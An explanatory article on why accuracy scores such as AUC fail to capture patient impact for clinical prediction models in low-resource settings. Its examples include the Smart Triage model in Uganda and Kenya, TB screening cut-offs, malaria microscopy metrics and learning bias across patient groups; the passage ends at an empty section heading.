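# Accuracy and patient impact in clinical machine learning for low-resource settings

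## Clinical prediction models and what they are for

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate something the health worker does not yet know, such as whether a child has pneumonia or how likely the child is to die within six months. The health worker uses the estimate to decide what to do. Some models are equations short enough to print on a card, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. In machine learning, a computer sets those numbers using the records of past patients.

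Researchers usually judge a clinical prediction model by its accuracy, meaning how well its outputs match the labels in the records. Patients benefit only from its impact, meaning the difference that using the model makes to their health or care. An accurate model can have little impact. This happens most easily in low-resource settings, which are health systems where staff, equipment, medicines or digital records fall well short of need.

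### A triage model at work

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive. At Jinja Regional Referral Hospital in eastern Uganda, the outpatient department sees about 100 patients a day and the children's ward admits about 5,000 children a year, according to the study protocol *Smart triage: triage and management of sepsis in children* (2020). Without triage, hospitals like this tend to see children in order of arrival, so a child with sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) can wait behind several children with colds. In *Smart triage: Development of a rapid pediatric triage algorithm*, Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022) used data from Jinja to build a model that identifies the sickest children when they arrive.

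The model needs nine inputs. Five are measurements: age, heart rate, temperature, blood oxygen level, and upper-arm circumference, which is small in malnourished children. The other four are yes-or-no observations: whether the parent is especially concerned, and whether the child has difficulty breathing, swelling or pallor. A trained nurse can collect all nine in under five minutes, according to *Improving pediatric care in Uganda with a digital platform* (2025).

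The program multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equation. The weight for parental concern is 1.793, so parental concern multiplies the odds of serious illness by about six. Each extra degree of temperature more than doubles the odds. If a child's other readings give a risk of 8%, the risk rises to about 34% when the parent is also concerned, and to about 59% when the child has difficulty breathing as well.

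Two cut-offs turn the probability into a decision. Kigo and colleagues classed children at 40% or above as emergencies, those between 8% and 40% as priority cases, and the rest as non-urgent. *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children* (Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's introduction in hospitals. Each family got a red, yellow or green lanyard matching the child's category, and staff were supposed to see those with red lanyards first. The software also included danger signs from existing guidelines, in case the model gave a low score to a child who was visibly very ill.

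### Labels and training

To set the weights, the computer needs records of past patients that include the answer, called the label. For Smart Triage, the label was positive if a hospital clinician admitted the child for more than 24 hours, if the child died within 24 hours of admission, or if the child was referred to another hospital within 48 hours. Most positive labels are admissions. Ansermino and colleagues describe admission as a surrogate for severity of illness. Admission is easier to record than severity, but it depends on the clinician's decision as well as the child's condition.

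Labels that more closely reflect what matters to patients are harder to collect. In *Prediction models for post-discharge mortality among under-five children with suspected sepsis*, Wiens, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which Ugandan children would die in the six months after leaving hospital. Field officers telephoned the families at two and four months and visited them at six. The project enrolled 8,810 children over several years and recorded 490 deaths after discharge, slightly more than the 470 in hospital.

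Training then means searching for the weights that make the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. "Closely" needs a definition, and the loss function supplies it: a single number that is large when predictions are bad and small when they are good. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of patients, yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave. Each patient adds a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a child had the outcome and the model gave 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. If the model gave 10%, it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. Logistic regression, the method behind Smart Triage, normally minimises this quantity.

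The formula contains only labels and probabilities, with no term for beds, drugs or nurses, or for whether anyone could have helped the child. It is also an average over patients, so training can lower it while predictions for a small group remain poor, which is one source of learning bias.

### Testing and scores

A model can fit its training records very well by learning patterns that occur in them only by chance. Researchers therefore score it on test data, which come from patients not used in training. An easy way to do this is cross-validation, in which they split the records into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. A harder test uses patients from somewhere else. Kigo and colleagues applied the Ugandan equation to 5,003 children at two public hospitals in Kenya, Mbagathi and Kiambu. Of these children, 338 had a positive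 label.

Any such test gives different results at different cut-offs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. The table below shows the results calculated from the Kenyan counts, with a last row for a rule that flags no one.

| Cut-off | Children flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Percent correct |
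|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2,617 | 89% (300 of 338) | 50% (2,348 of 4,665) | 53% |
| 40% | 598 | 52% (177 of 338) | 91% (4,244 of 4,665) | 88% |
| No one flagged | 0 | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The useless rule has the highest percent correct because few children had the outcome. This is why medical papers seldom rely on percent correct alone.

The most common summary is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Smart Triage reached 0.82 across the two Kenyan hospitals. The models of Wiens and colleagues scored 0.77 for infants up to six months and 0.75 for older children. Both scores were about 0.02 lower in cross-validation.

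AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. The Ugandan equation was poorly calibrated in Kenya, where clinicians admitted far fewer children than it predicted. Kigo and colleagues therefore had to lower the equation's constant, which turned a predicted 8% into roughly 2%. The ranking of the children, and so the AUC, stayed the same, but the old cut-offs no longer suited the new probabilities.

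The Kenyan test is good by the standards of the field, but it excluded children who needed treatment within 15 minutes of arrival, because seeking consent would have delayed their care. Its results therefore apply mainly to children whose condition was less obvious, for whom a triage model is arguably most useful.

### What is scarce, and why decisions compete

The most visible shortage is of staff. African countries face a projected gap of more than six million health professionals by 2035 (Global Issues, *More health workers, stronger systems*, 2026). In August 2026, the continent's health ministers committed to 3 million additional workers by that year (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers*, 2026). Yet more than half of newly qualified African doctors, nurses and midwives do not find a job immediately after graduating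 (United Nations, *África quer formar e reter 3 milhões de novos profissionais de saúde*, 2026). Part of the shortage is therefore a lack of paid jobs, which a prediction model does not address.

At the hospitals that introduced Smart Triage, Ansermino and colleagues found that medicine stock-outs and lack of staff were the biggest causes of delay. Record-keeping is also a problem. Mathur, Purkayastha and Gichoya (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, describe clinics where electricity could fail for weeks and where staff at one site in western Kenya kept every record on both paper and computer for years. A woman with HIV might move to the antenatal clinic during pregnancy and back after the birth, while her baby went to a third clinic, and no single system held all their records.

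Capacity is the number of patients who can receive an intervention in a given period. When it is smaller than the number who need the intervention, giving a place to one patient means that another goes without. The 40% cut-off in Kenya put 598 children at the front of the queue. Of these, 421 did not have the outcome, while 161 children who did have it waited behind them. Some of the 421 may well have needed quick attention anyway, since the label records admission rather than urgency, but each of them took up some of a nurse's time.

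Scarcity can even affect who is defined as needing care. Mathur and colleagues recall that in the 1990s and early 2000s, clinicians started HIV treatment only when a patient's count of certain white blood cells had fallen to 200, because there were not enough drugs and the sickest had to come first. When funding increased the supply, the threshold rose to 350, although the disease had not changed.

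### Necessary, but not sufficient

Accuracy can be necessary for impact without being sufficient for it. If the Smart Triage score were unrelated to illness, red lanyards would go to children at random, and the sickest would be no better off than under first come, first served. But even with an accurate score, patients benefit only if there is an effective treatment, a supply of it, and someone free to give it while it can still help.

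Care may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with a model's predictions. In their trial, Ansermino and colleagues compared one hospital using Smart Triage with one control hospital in each country, and measured the time from a child's arrival to intravenous antimicrobials. In Kenya, that time fell by 133 minutes at the control hospital during the baseline period, when no one was using the model. The researchers suspect that collecting the data had changed how staff worked.

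At the Kenyan hospital with Smart Triage, the estimated median time fell from 171 to 73 minutes over the implementation period, while it rose by about 50 minutes at the control hospital. In Uganda, Smart Triage brought no lasting improvement over the control, although staff in both countries had the same kind of score and the same lanyards. Ansermino and colleagues attributed the Ugandan result to COVID-19, a short study and a lack of resources.

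I̶t is worth being careful with the Kenyan success as well.

The fall began after a sudden rise of 74 minutes during a staff shortage around the December holidays, and the median over the whole implementation period (123 minutes) was no better than at baseline (115). Deaths within seven days fell at both hospitals with Smart Triage, but the numbers were small (from 11 to 4 in Uganda), and Ansermino and colleagues advise caution about them.

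### The history of the argument

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) argued that machine learning research rewards the wrong thing. Wagstaff reviewed 152 papers from the field's main conference of the previous year and found that, of the 148 that reported experiments, only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff objected that scores such as percent correct and AUC have the same range for every problem but not the same meaning. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Wagstaff asked researchers to measure dollars saved or lives preserved instead, and set six "Impact Challenges", one of which was to save a human life through a diagnosis or intervention recommended by a machine-learning system.

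Wagstaff also answered the worry that this means giving up on performance. A neighbour who runs two miles to fetch the doctor for a sick child does not need Olympic speed, only enough for the doctor to arrive in time. On this view, the job determines how much accuracy is necessary, and any more may bring no benefit.

Mathur and colleagues made the same point about global health. They noted that much of the research there aims to make up for missing experts and so reports AUC, which may not track clinical outcomes. They also doubted that aim, because Africa's growing working-age population could fill the gaps. The projected shortage of six million workers makes that look too hopeful, but the graduates without posts suggest they were right that expertise is not the only thing missing. They preferred shared record systems and tools that build up the health workers already there.

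Others made the demand specific to particular diseases. *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (2021) says that a sepsis model should find the cases clinicians miss, and early enough to act; finding cases that everyone has already spotted adds little. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (2022) attributes slow progress to ill-suited metrics and inattention to clinical needs.

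*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), which Wagstaff co-wrote twelve years after the original paper, separates machine learning *on* healthcare data from machine learning *for* healthcare. The former treats medicine as a source of interesting technical problems. The paper points out that even a correct prediction may come too late, concern an event that no one can prevent, or repeat what the clinician already knows. Its new challenges go beyond saving one life. One is a model for high-risk pregnancies that at least halves the gap in maternal deaths between Black and white patients at an American hospital, and another is a chest X-ray model with significant clinical impact in three countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Such goals require impact metrics, which measure or estimate the change a model brings about.

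These papers rely mostly on argument and examples. Balagopalan and colleagues say it is their opinion that the field has had limited impact, though they have a good example in COVID-19, when researchers published several hundred models and only a handful looked promising enough for clinical use.

### Models for hospitalised children

In the systematic review *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children*, Nkhono, van Lieshout and colleagues (2026) searched for every machine-learning study of children in hospital in low- and middle-income countries. They found 26, all from Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Half aimed mainly to predict death. The median sample size was 1,291 patients, and the median AUC was 0.81.

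The reviewers placed each model on a nine-step scale of readiness for the clinic. Twenty-one were still prototypes or in development (levels 3 and 4). Three had reached validation on other realistic data (level 5), and two had run in real time inside a hospital's systems without affecting care (level 6). None had reached level 7, where staff begin to use the model in their work, or level 8, where researchers evaluate its effect on clinical outcomes.

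Nkhono and colleagues suggest that an AUC above 0.80 points to potential clinical feasibility, which seems generous. No model got past level 6, so the 26 studies cannot show whether a model at 0.85 helps children more than one at 0.75, or whether either helps at all. The reviewers found similar readiness in high-income countries, though poorer countries face the extra obstacle of missing data infrastructure.

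The review may also understate what simpler tools have done. It left out studies that used only conventional statistics, and Smart Triage, a plain logistic regression with nine inputs, is not among the 26. By the end of 2022, hospitals in Kenya and Uganda had used it to triage 5,331 children.

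## What accuracy scores leave out

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have, using a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The test finds 9 of the 10 ill people and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. It is right about 900 people in total, so its accuracy is 90%. A model that called everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 99% but miss all 10 ill people.

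Of the 108 people the test flags, only 9 (about 8%) are ill. This share is the positive predictive value, or precision, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on the test. If 200 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would flag 180 of them and 80 healthy people. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but its precision would rise to 69%.

### What 99 false alarms cost

Someone has to check each alarm, and in tuberculosis screening this often means testing sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) on a GeneXpert machine. A common version has four slots, and each test takes about two hours. *Cost and operational impact of promoting upfront GeneXpert MTB/RIF test referrals*, a study from India, puts the limit at 16 tests a day, while *Missed opportunities for integrated testing of HIV and tuberculosis*, from Lesotho, uses 12 as a practical figure.

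At 12 tests a day, a clinic with one machine needs nine working days to test the 108 people flagged, and more than eight of those days go to people without the disease. The nine people who are ill wait in the same queue, as does anyone else who needs the machine. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of collecting a sample, testing it and delivering the result in Uganda at about $18, so the 99 false alarms would cost about $1,800.

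The test is still worth having. Without it, the clinic would have to put all 1,000 people through the machine to find the ill ones, which would take 83 days.

Real screening can produce more negative results per case found than the 11 in the invented example. The Ugandan programme X-rayed 90,668 people and used software to score the images. Staff then tested 14,630 sputum samples, some from people who had no X-ray, mostly because they were pregnant. Of these tests, 511 were positive, so there were about 28 negative results for each case found.

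### Unequal errors and the choice of cut-off

Percent correct counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally, but in medicine they are rarely equally bad. The choice of cut-off implies a view of how much worse one is than the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common cut-off for more extensive surgery is 10%. Among women with a risk of exactly 10%, one in ten has cancer, so a surgeon who operates at that risk accepts nine needless major operations for each woman with cancer who gets the right one. That is reasonable only if the benefit to her is at least nine times the harm of a needless operation.

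A cut-off of t implies that missing a case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians from several countries considered cut-offs from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5. The 8% cut-off in Smart Triage implies that missing a seriously ill child is 11.5 times as bad as giving a priority place to a child who does not need it.

At a cut-off of 50% the ratio is 1, so the two errors count equally. Researchers often use this cut-off by default, though it rarely matches a real clinical trade-off (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, 2026). A Brazilian study of 17,018 COVID-19 inpatients, *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026), shows how much can depend on the choice of cut-off. The researchers trained a model to predict which patients would need dialysis, and 9.5%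 did.

| Cut-off | Percent correct | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 37% | 54% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 90% | 56% | 48% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 87% | 84% | 40% | 0.93 |

The model finds more than twice as many of the patients who will need dialysis when the cut-off is 10% rather than 50%, but its accuracy is lower. In a hospital without dialysis machines, the patients it misses at 50% should have had an early transfer.

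Where laboratory capacity is small, it may determine the cut-off for referral. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where software gave each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 100. The team could screen up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could take only about 30 referrals from the software, or 35%. The team started with a cut-off of 25, which matched the radiologists' past referral rate with a small safety margin. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. After eight months it found that only 7 of 473 tests on people scoring 28 to 31 had been positive, and raised the cut-off to 32.

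The cut-off of 60 recommended by the software's maker would have avoided 1,579 of 2,218 tests and missed 88 of 340 cases. The true number of missed cases would probably have been higher, because the 340 include only people who scored 28 or more. AUC depends only on how the software ranks people, which is the same at every cut-off, so it could not have helped the team choose one.

The team in Manila also bought more machines and hired technicians, so its capacity depended partly on money. Johnson and colleagues estimated what different cut-offs would cost in Uganda, where the software's scores ran from 0 to 1. Per 1,000 people X-rayed, a cut-off of 0.5 would lead to 65 sputum tests and 4.8 cases found. A cut-off of 0.1 would lead to 161 tests and 5.6 cases, or 120 more tests for each extra case. The average cost per case would be only a little higher at the lower cut-off ($1,299 against $1,151),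 because the cost of the X-rays would be spread over more cases. But each extra case found by lowering the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1 would cost $2,816. A programme deciding whether to lower its cut-off needs that last figure, which the average doesn't show.

### Probabilities that are wrong

A cut-off of 10% has its intended meaning only if about 10% of the patients given that risk have the condition. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women whose records were not used to build it, the AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. They point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC. No woman would then reach the 10% cut-off, even if she clearly had cancer.

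Percent correct can fall when a model's probabilities become more accurate. After researchers corrected ADNEX's underestimates of cancer risk, more women had a predicted risk above the 10% cut-off. The model missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Percent correct fell because it weights both errors equally, and the added false alarms outnumbered the extra cancers caught.

The Kenyan test of Smart Triage had the opposite problem, since children with a predicted risk of 8% had a real risk of roughly 2%. Among children right at the old cut-off, staff who kept using it would have prioritised about 49 who did not need priority for each one who was seriously ill, instead of 11.5. That could defeat the purpose of triage in a crowded outpatient department. Cabitza and colleagues recommend checking calibration around the cut-off that clinicians will use, since a model that is right on average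 can still be wrong there.

### What AUC averages over

AUC avoids choosing a cut-off by averaging sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Half of that range lies above 50%, where the clinic in the invented example would send at least 495 healthy people to its one machine. No clinic would work that way, but AUC gives those rates the same weight as the realistic ones.

For a test that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an AUC of 0.75, and so does one with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Among the 1,000 people, the first test finds 6 of the ill and raises 99 false alarms, which is about nine days' work for the machine. The second finds 9 and raises 396, which is 34 days' work. The better choice depends on how dangerous the disease is and what else the machine could be used for.

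One remedy is to calculate the area only over the false-alarm rates that matter. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated two models that the full AUC did not distinguish, although one was much better among the highest-scoring patients. The area up to a false-alarm rate of 10% clearly distinguished them. Cabitza and colleagues also favour restricting the range.

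Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because an acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common the condition is. With 90% sensitivity, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 11 false alarms per case found when 1% of people are ill, and fewer than one when 20% are. They prefer to report the full AUC with a calibration plot and net benefit, which weighs missed cases against false alarms according to the cut-off. A clinic that already knows how many confirmatory tests it can run may only need to know how many cases the model would find with that number of tests.

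### The dispute over rare conditions

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* makes the stronger claim that AUC often overestimates performance when the condition is rare. Its main example is the dialysis model, which had an AUC of 0.93 but a sensitivity of 37%.

AUC itself, however, does not depend on prevalence. It is calculated from sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, which are measured separately among the ill and the healthy, so adding more healthy people of the same kind does not change it. Richardson and colleagues checked this by simulating datasets of 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% or 50% positives, and found that a given model's typical AUC was the same in all three. The dialysis figures fit this fairly well. The low sensitivity came from the 50% cut-off, and with a 10% cut-off the same model found 84% of cases. The model ranked patients well, as its AUC indicated,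 but its probabilities were too extreme.

The usual alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall). This area changes with prevalence, so researchers cannot easily compare it between hospitals. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of patients, with the condition in 5% of one and 1% of the other. Choosing models by the precision-recall area improved predictions mainly for the group with more cases, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made predictions worse for the other group. On real data, the effect was clearer when the groups' rates were far apart, and the results were mixed when the rates were close.

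When a condition is rare, a study may have too few cases to estimate AUC well. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used health records in which 0.92% of entries had a suicide attempt as the outcome. The reliability of the AUC estimate depended on the number of events, not their rate, and the bias was close to zero with 1,000 events. The Kenyan test of Smart Triage had 338 events. Half of the studies in the review of models for hospitalised children had fewer than 1,300 patients in total, so their AUCs for an outcome like death are probably much less certain than two decimal places suggest.

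The defenders of AUC seem right on the narrow point, but they do not claim that a high AUC makes a model useful. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no threshold above which it does. The simulations also assume that ill patients look equally ill in every setting, but a hospital may see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, than a village screening programme does.

### Counting blood cells instead of patients

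Accuracy scores for malaria microscopy models can measure something far removed from the clinical question. In malaria microscopy, a technician smears a patient's blood on a glass slide, stains it and looks for parasites. Many research models automate the last step by labelling each red blood cell as infected or healthy, and their developers report the AUC over all the cells.

*Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* shows that a model can have an AUC of 0.999 and still produce 50 false positives for every parasite. A microlitre of blood holds about 5 million red cells, and a clinically useful test must detect about 100 parasites in that volume, so there are 50,000 healthy cells for each infected one. If the model wrongly flags one healthy cell in a thousand, it produces 5,000 false positives per microlitre. Developers can also raise the AUC by including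 more objects that are easy to dismiss, even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

Precision has a similar weakness because it depends on how many parasites are in the blood. A model that detects every parasite with 99% precision on samples with 10,000 parasites per microlitre produces about 100 false positives per microlitre. In a patient with 100 parasites per microlitre, the same number of false positives lowers precision to 50%.

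Pooling cells from different patients also distorts accuracy scores, because heavily infected patients contribute most of the parasites. Suppose one malaria patient has 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three others have 300 each. A model that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has found 98% of the parasites but only 25% of the patients.

The paper therefore proposes measuring errors separately for each patient. The false-positive rate becomes the number of objects per microlitre that the model wrongly counts as parasites, measured in people known not to have malaria. The variation in this rate between people matters most. If every slide had exactly 50 false positives per microlitre, the program could subtract 50 without losing accuracy. But if some slides have 10 and others 90, a light infection can produce the same count as a dirty slide from an uninfected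 person.

This variation largely determines the limit of detection, which is roughly the lowest number of parasites per microlitre at which the model can reliably tell infected patients from uninfected ones. Let μ be the average false-positive rate, σ its standard deviation between patients, and S the average share of parasites that the model finds. If the rates follow a bell curve, a cut-off of μ + 1.65σ flagged objects gives a specificity of 95%. The hardest infected patient to diagnose is one with an unusually clean slide, with only μ − 1.65σ false positives, because real parasites must make up the difference. If L is the number of parasites per microlitre, the patient just reaches the cut-off when

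L × S + μ − 1.65σ = μ + 1.65σ, so L = 3.3σ / S

The average μ cancels out. If the model finds 80% of parasites and σ is 20, the limit is about 83 parasites per microlitre, which meets the requirement of 100. If σ is 40, the limit is 165 and the model fails, even if its average false-positive rate is the same. Expert microscopists reach a limit of about 50. The researchers found the formula slightly optimistic and give a modified version for the common case in which a few slides have very high false-positive rates. Developers can use the formula without collecting many samples from lightly infected patients, which are hard to obtain.

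The other two metrics are sensitivity and specificity in the usual clinical sense, calculated per patient. The paper warns that patient-level sensitivity means little unless researchers also report specificity and how heavily infected the patients were. A model may detect infection in every patient with more than 1,000 parasites per microlitre but in hardly any with fewer than 50. To address this, the World Health Organization's test for human microscopists uses 20 positive slides with 80 to 200 parasites per microlitre and 20 negative slides.

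The paper gives 90% as the usual specificity requirement in malaria diagnosis. If 10 of 1,000 people tested are infected, 90% specificity means 99 false positives, so readers need the local prevalence to interpret even a patient-level score.

The proposal is based on one group's decade of work, and the group's own algorithms still fell short of clinical needs in field trials. This is partly because clinics stain and prepare slides differently, which changes the false-positive rates. The same model may therefore need a different cut-off at each clinic, and the lightest infection it can detect will also differ.

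## Learning bias: how average accuracy neglects some patients

A large group of patients can dominate a model's training, which leaves smaller groups with worse predictions, just as one heavily infected patient can dominate a malaria model's accuracy score.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call this learning bias, which arises when "modeling choices amplify performance disparities across different examples in the data". These choices include the type of model, its size and, most importantly, the objective, which is usually an average measure of accuracy such as cross-entropy.

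### How the average hides a group

If the training patients fall into groups, the average loss is

average loss = Σ s_g × L_g

Here s_g is the share of records from group g, and L_g is the average loss within that group. If a group supplies 1% of the records, raising its loss by one unit adds only 0.01 to the total. Training to minimize the total will therefore raise the group's loss by one unit if doing so lowers the average loss for everyone else by more than about 0.01.

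Suppose a developer has records that are 90% urban and 10% rural, and must choose between two models.

| | Urban patients wrong | Rural patients wrong | Overall, 90% urban | Overall, 90% rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Model B | 7% | 15% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

A developer who chooses by average accuracy will pick model A, which makes 75 errors per 1,000 patients in the developer's records, while model B makes 78. But in a district where 90% of patients are rural, A makes 275 errors per 1,000 and B makes 142. B makes fewer errors than A wherever more than about 12% of patients are rural.

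The developer also has weak evidence for preferring A. With 1,000 test patients, a difference of three errors could easily be due to chance. The difference among the 100 rural patients, 30 errors against 15, is much less likely to be due to chance. Reporting the two groups separately would have shown this without any extra testing.

Even for the original population, the choice of A is debatable. A planner who counts every error equally would choose A, but one who thinks an error does more harm in a village, where the next clinic may be a day away, could reasonably prefer B.

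If a model is flexible, has enough records of both groups and can tell them apart from its inputs, it can fit each group as well as the data allow, and their shares of the data hardly matter, even if one group is small. The smaller group can be neglected when one set of weights has to serve patients who need different ones. Smart Triage, for example, has a single weight for parental concern. If parents in one district voiced concern much more readily than parents elsewhere, training would set the weight close to the value that suited the larger number of children.

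In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) describe the same problem in terms of gradients, the pull that each patient's error exerts on the model's weights during training. They argue that the pull of rare patients is necessarily suppressed in proportion to their number. This is slightly too strong, because badly predicted patients pull harder than well predicted ones. Training settles where the pulls balance, so if a group has 1% of the records, the average pull of its patients must be 99 times that of the rest. The group therefore has some influence, but only to the extent that the model predicts its patients badly.

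### Other sources of harm

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), the first version of the framework, listed six sources of harm. The final version added learning bias as a seventh. The table gives a medical example of each source, and some of the examples are invented.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The records are correct but reflect an unjust world | Poor patients die more often because they could not pay for care |
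| Representation bias | Some patients are too few in the data | Pregnant people make up 5% of a sample of young adults |
| Measurement bias | A recorded value is a poor substitute for the real one | Clinicians miss a disease more often in women, so the diagnosis is missing |
| Aggregation bias | One formula covers groups that need different ones | A blood-sugar marker has a different meaning in different ethnic groups |
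| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens the gap between groups | Training for average accuracy favours urban patients |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the patients | Developers test a rural model at a city hospital |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something else | Staff use a triage score to decide who gets a bed |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women, and the model improves. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women poorly. It fails because his labels are ratings by people who undervalued women, and adding more of those labels repeats the error. The next section covers this kind of label bias.

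Several sources of bias can occur together. Learning bias usually requires some patients to be under-represented in the data, and it is more likely to harm accuracy for some patients when the model must use one formula for everyone.

### Missed deaths in American records

In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022), Afrose, Song and colleagues trained standard neural networks on two large American datasets and evaluated them separately for each patient group. One network used 14,681 intensive-care records to predict death in hospital. About 71% of the patients were white and 10% were Black, and 13.5% of all patients died.

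The model scored well overall, with 85% accuracy and an AUC of 0.86, but it identified only 61% of the deaths, and only 50% of those among Black patients. Among patients under 30, who made up 4% of the records, only 9% of those predicted to die did so, compared with 40% of all patients predicted to die. This proportion, called precision, falls when deaths are rarer, so a lower death rate among the young may explain part of the gap.

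The failures did not follow each group's share of the data very closely. Hispanic patients were also a minority, yet the model correctly predicted 83% of their deaths. A second network used 199,000 records to predict death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. It did about as well for men as for women, though men made up only 0.6% of the records. It correctly predicted 74% of deaths among Black patients, more than in any other racial group. By age, it correctly predicted 58% of deaths among patients in their forties and 91% among those aged 90 or over, most of whom died within the five years.

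Some of the differences may also be noise. For certain groups, the data used to choose cut-offs contained only about 200 patients. At a death rate of 13.5%, that is about 27 deaths, and the difference between predicting 50% and 61% of them is three patients. The study is good evidence that an overall score can hide serious failures, but weaker evidence that a group's small share of the average caused them.

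### One model for Britain and Vietnam

Hospitals in poorer countries often have too few digital records to train a model on their own, so pooling data with hospitals in richer countries is attractive. Yang, Clifton and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Machine Learning Bias Between High Income and Low-Middle Income Countries* (2024), with a model that detects COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. Of the 42,385 training records, 1,092 (2.6%) came from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the rest came from four British hospital groups.

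The researchers trained an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They also trained two networks with methods intended to reduce differences between hospitals. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to detect the hospital's influence on the predictions, so that the main network can be adjusted to remove it. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for correct answers, and the researchers designed the rewards to discourage differences between hospitals.

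| Model | AUC at the British sites | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | Specificity in Ho Chi Minh City |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.78 | 24% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.76 | 23% |

The ordinary network performed much worse in Vietnam, but the comparison between countries is not fair. The British records came from emergency departments, where a patient without COVID-19 might have a broken leg. The Vietnamese records came from the intensive care units of an infectious disease hospital, where such a patient might well have pneumonia, which looks much more like COVID-19. The Vietnamese hospital also took temperatures under the arm with non-digital thermometers, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its busy staff counted breaths carefully only when a patient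 looked unwell.

Comparing the models within Vietnam avoids this problem, since the patients and inputs are the same. XGBoost scored 0.84 there and the ordinary network 0.72, although the two did about equally well in Britain. A developer with mainly British test data would have seen little reason to prefer either model, even though the choice would have mattered much more in Ho Chi Minh City.

The low specificities also result from the cut-offs, which the researchers chose so that each model would catch about 90% of cases in a pooled dataset. Only 1.1% of the patients in that dataset were Vietnamese. At the Vietnamese hospital, the ordinary network flagged 97% of patients with COVID-19 and 83% of those without it. Of the patients it flagged, 79% had the disease, compared with about 75% of all patients in the hospital's data, so being flagged barely changed a patient's likelihood of having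 it. Yang and colleagues suggest that each site may need its own cut-off.

The special training methods improved the network's performance on Vietnamese patients but slightly lowered its average performance. With reinforcement learning, its overall AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.86. The network still did worse in Vietnam than plain XGBoost, which suggests trying a different kind of model before using elaborate training methods to correct the bias.

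### An audit in Brazil

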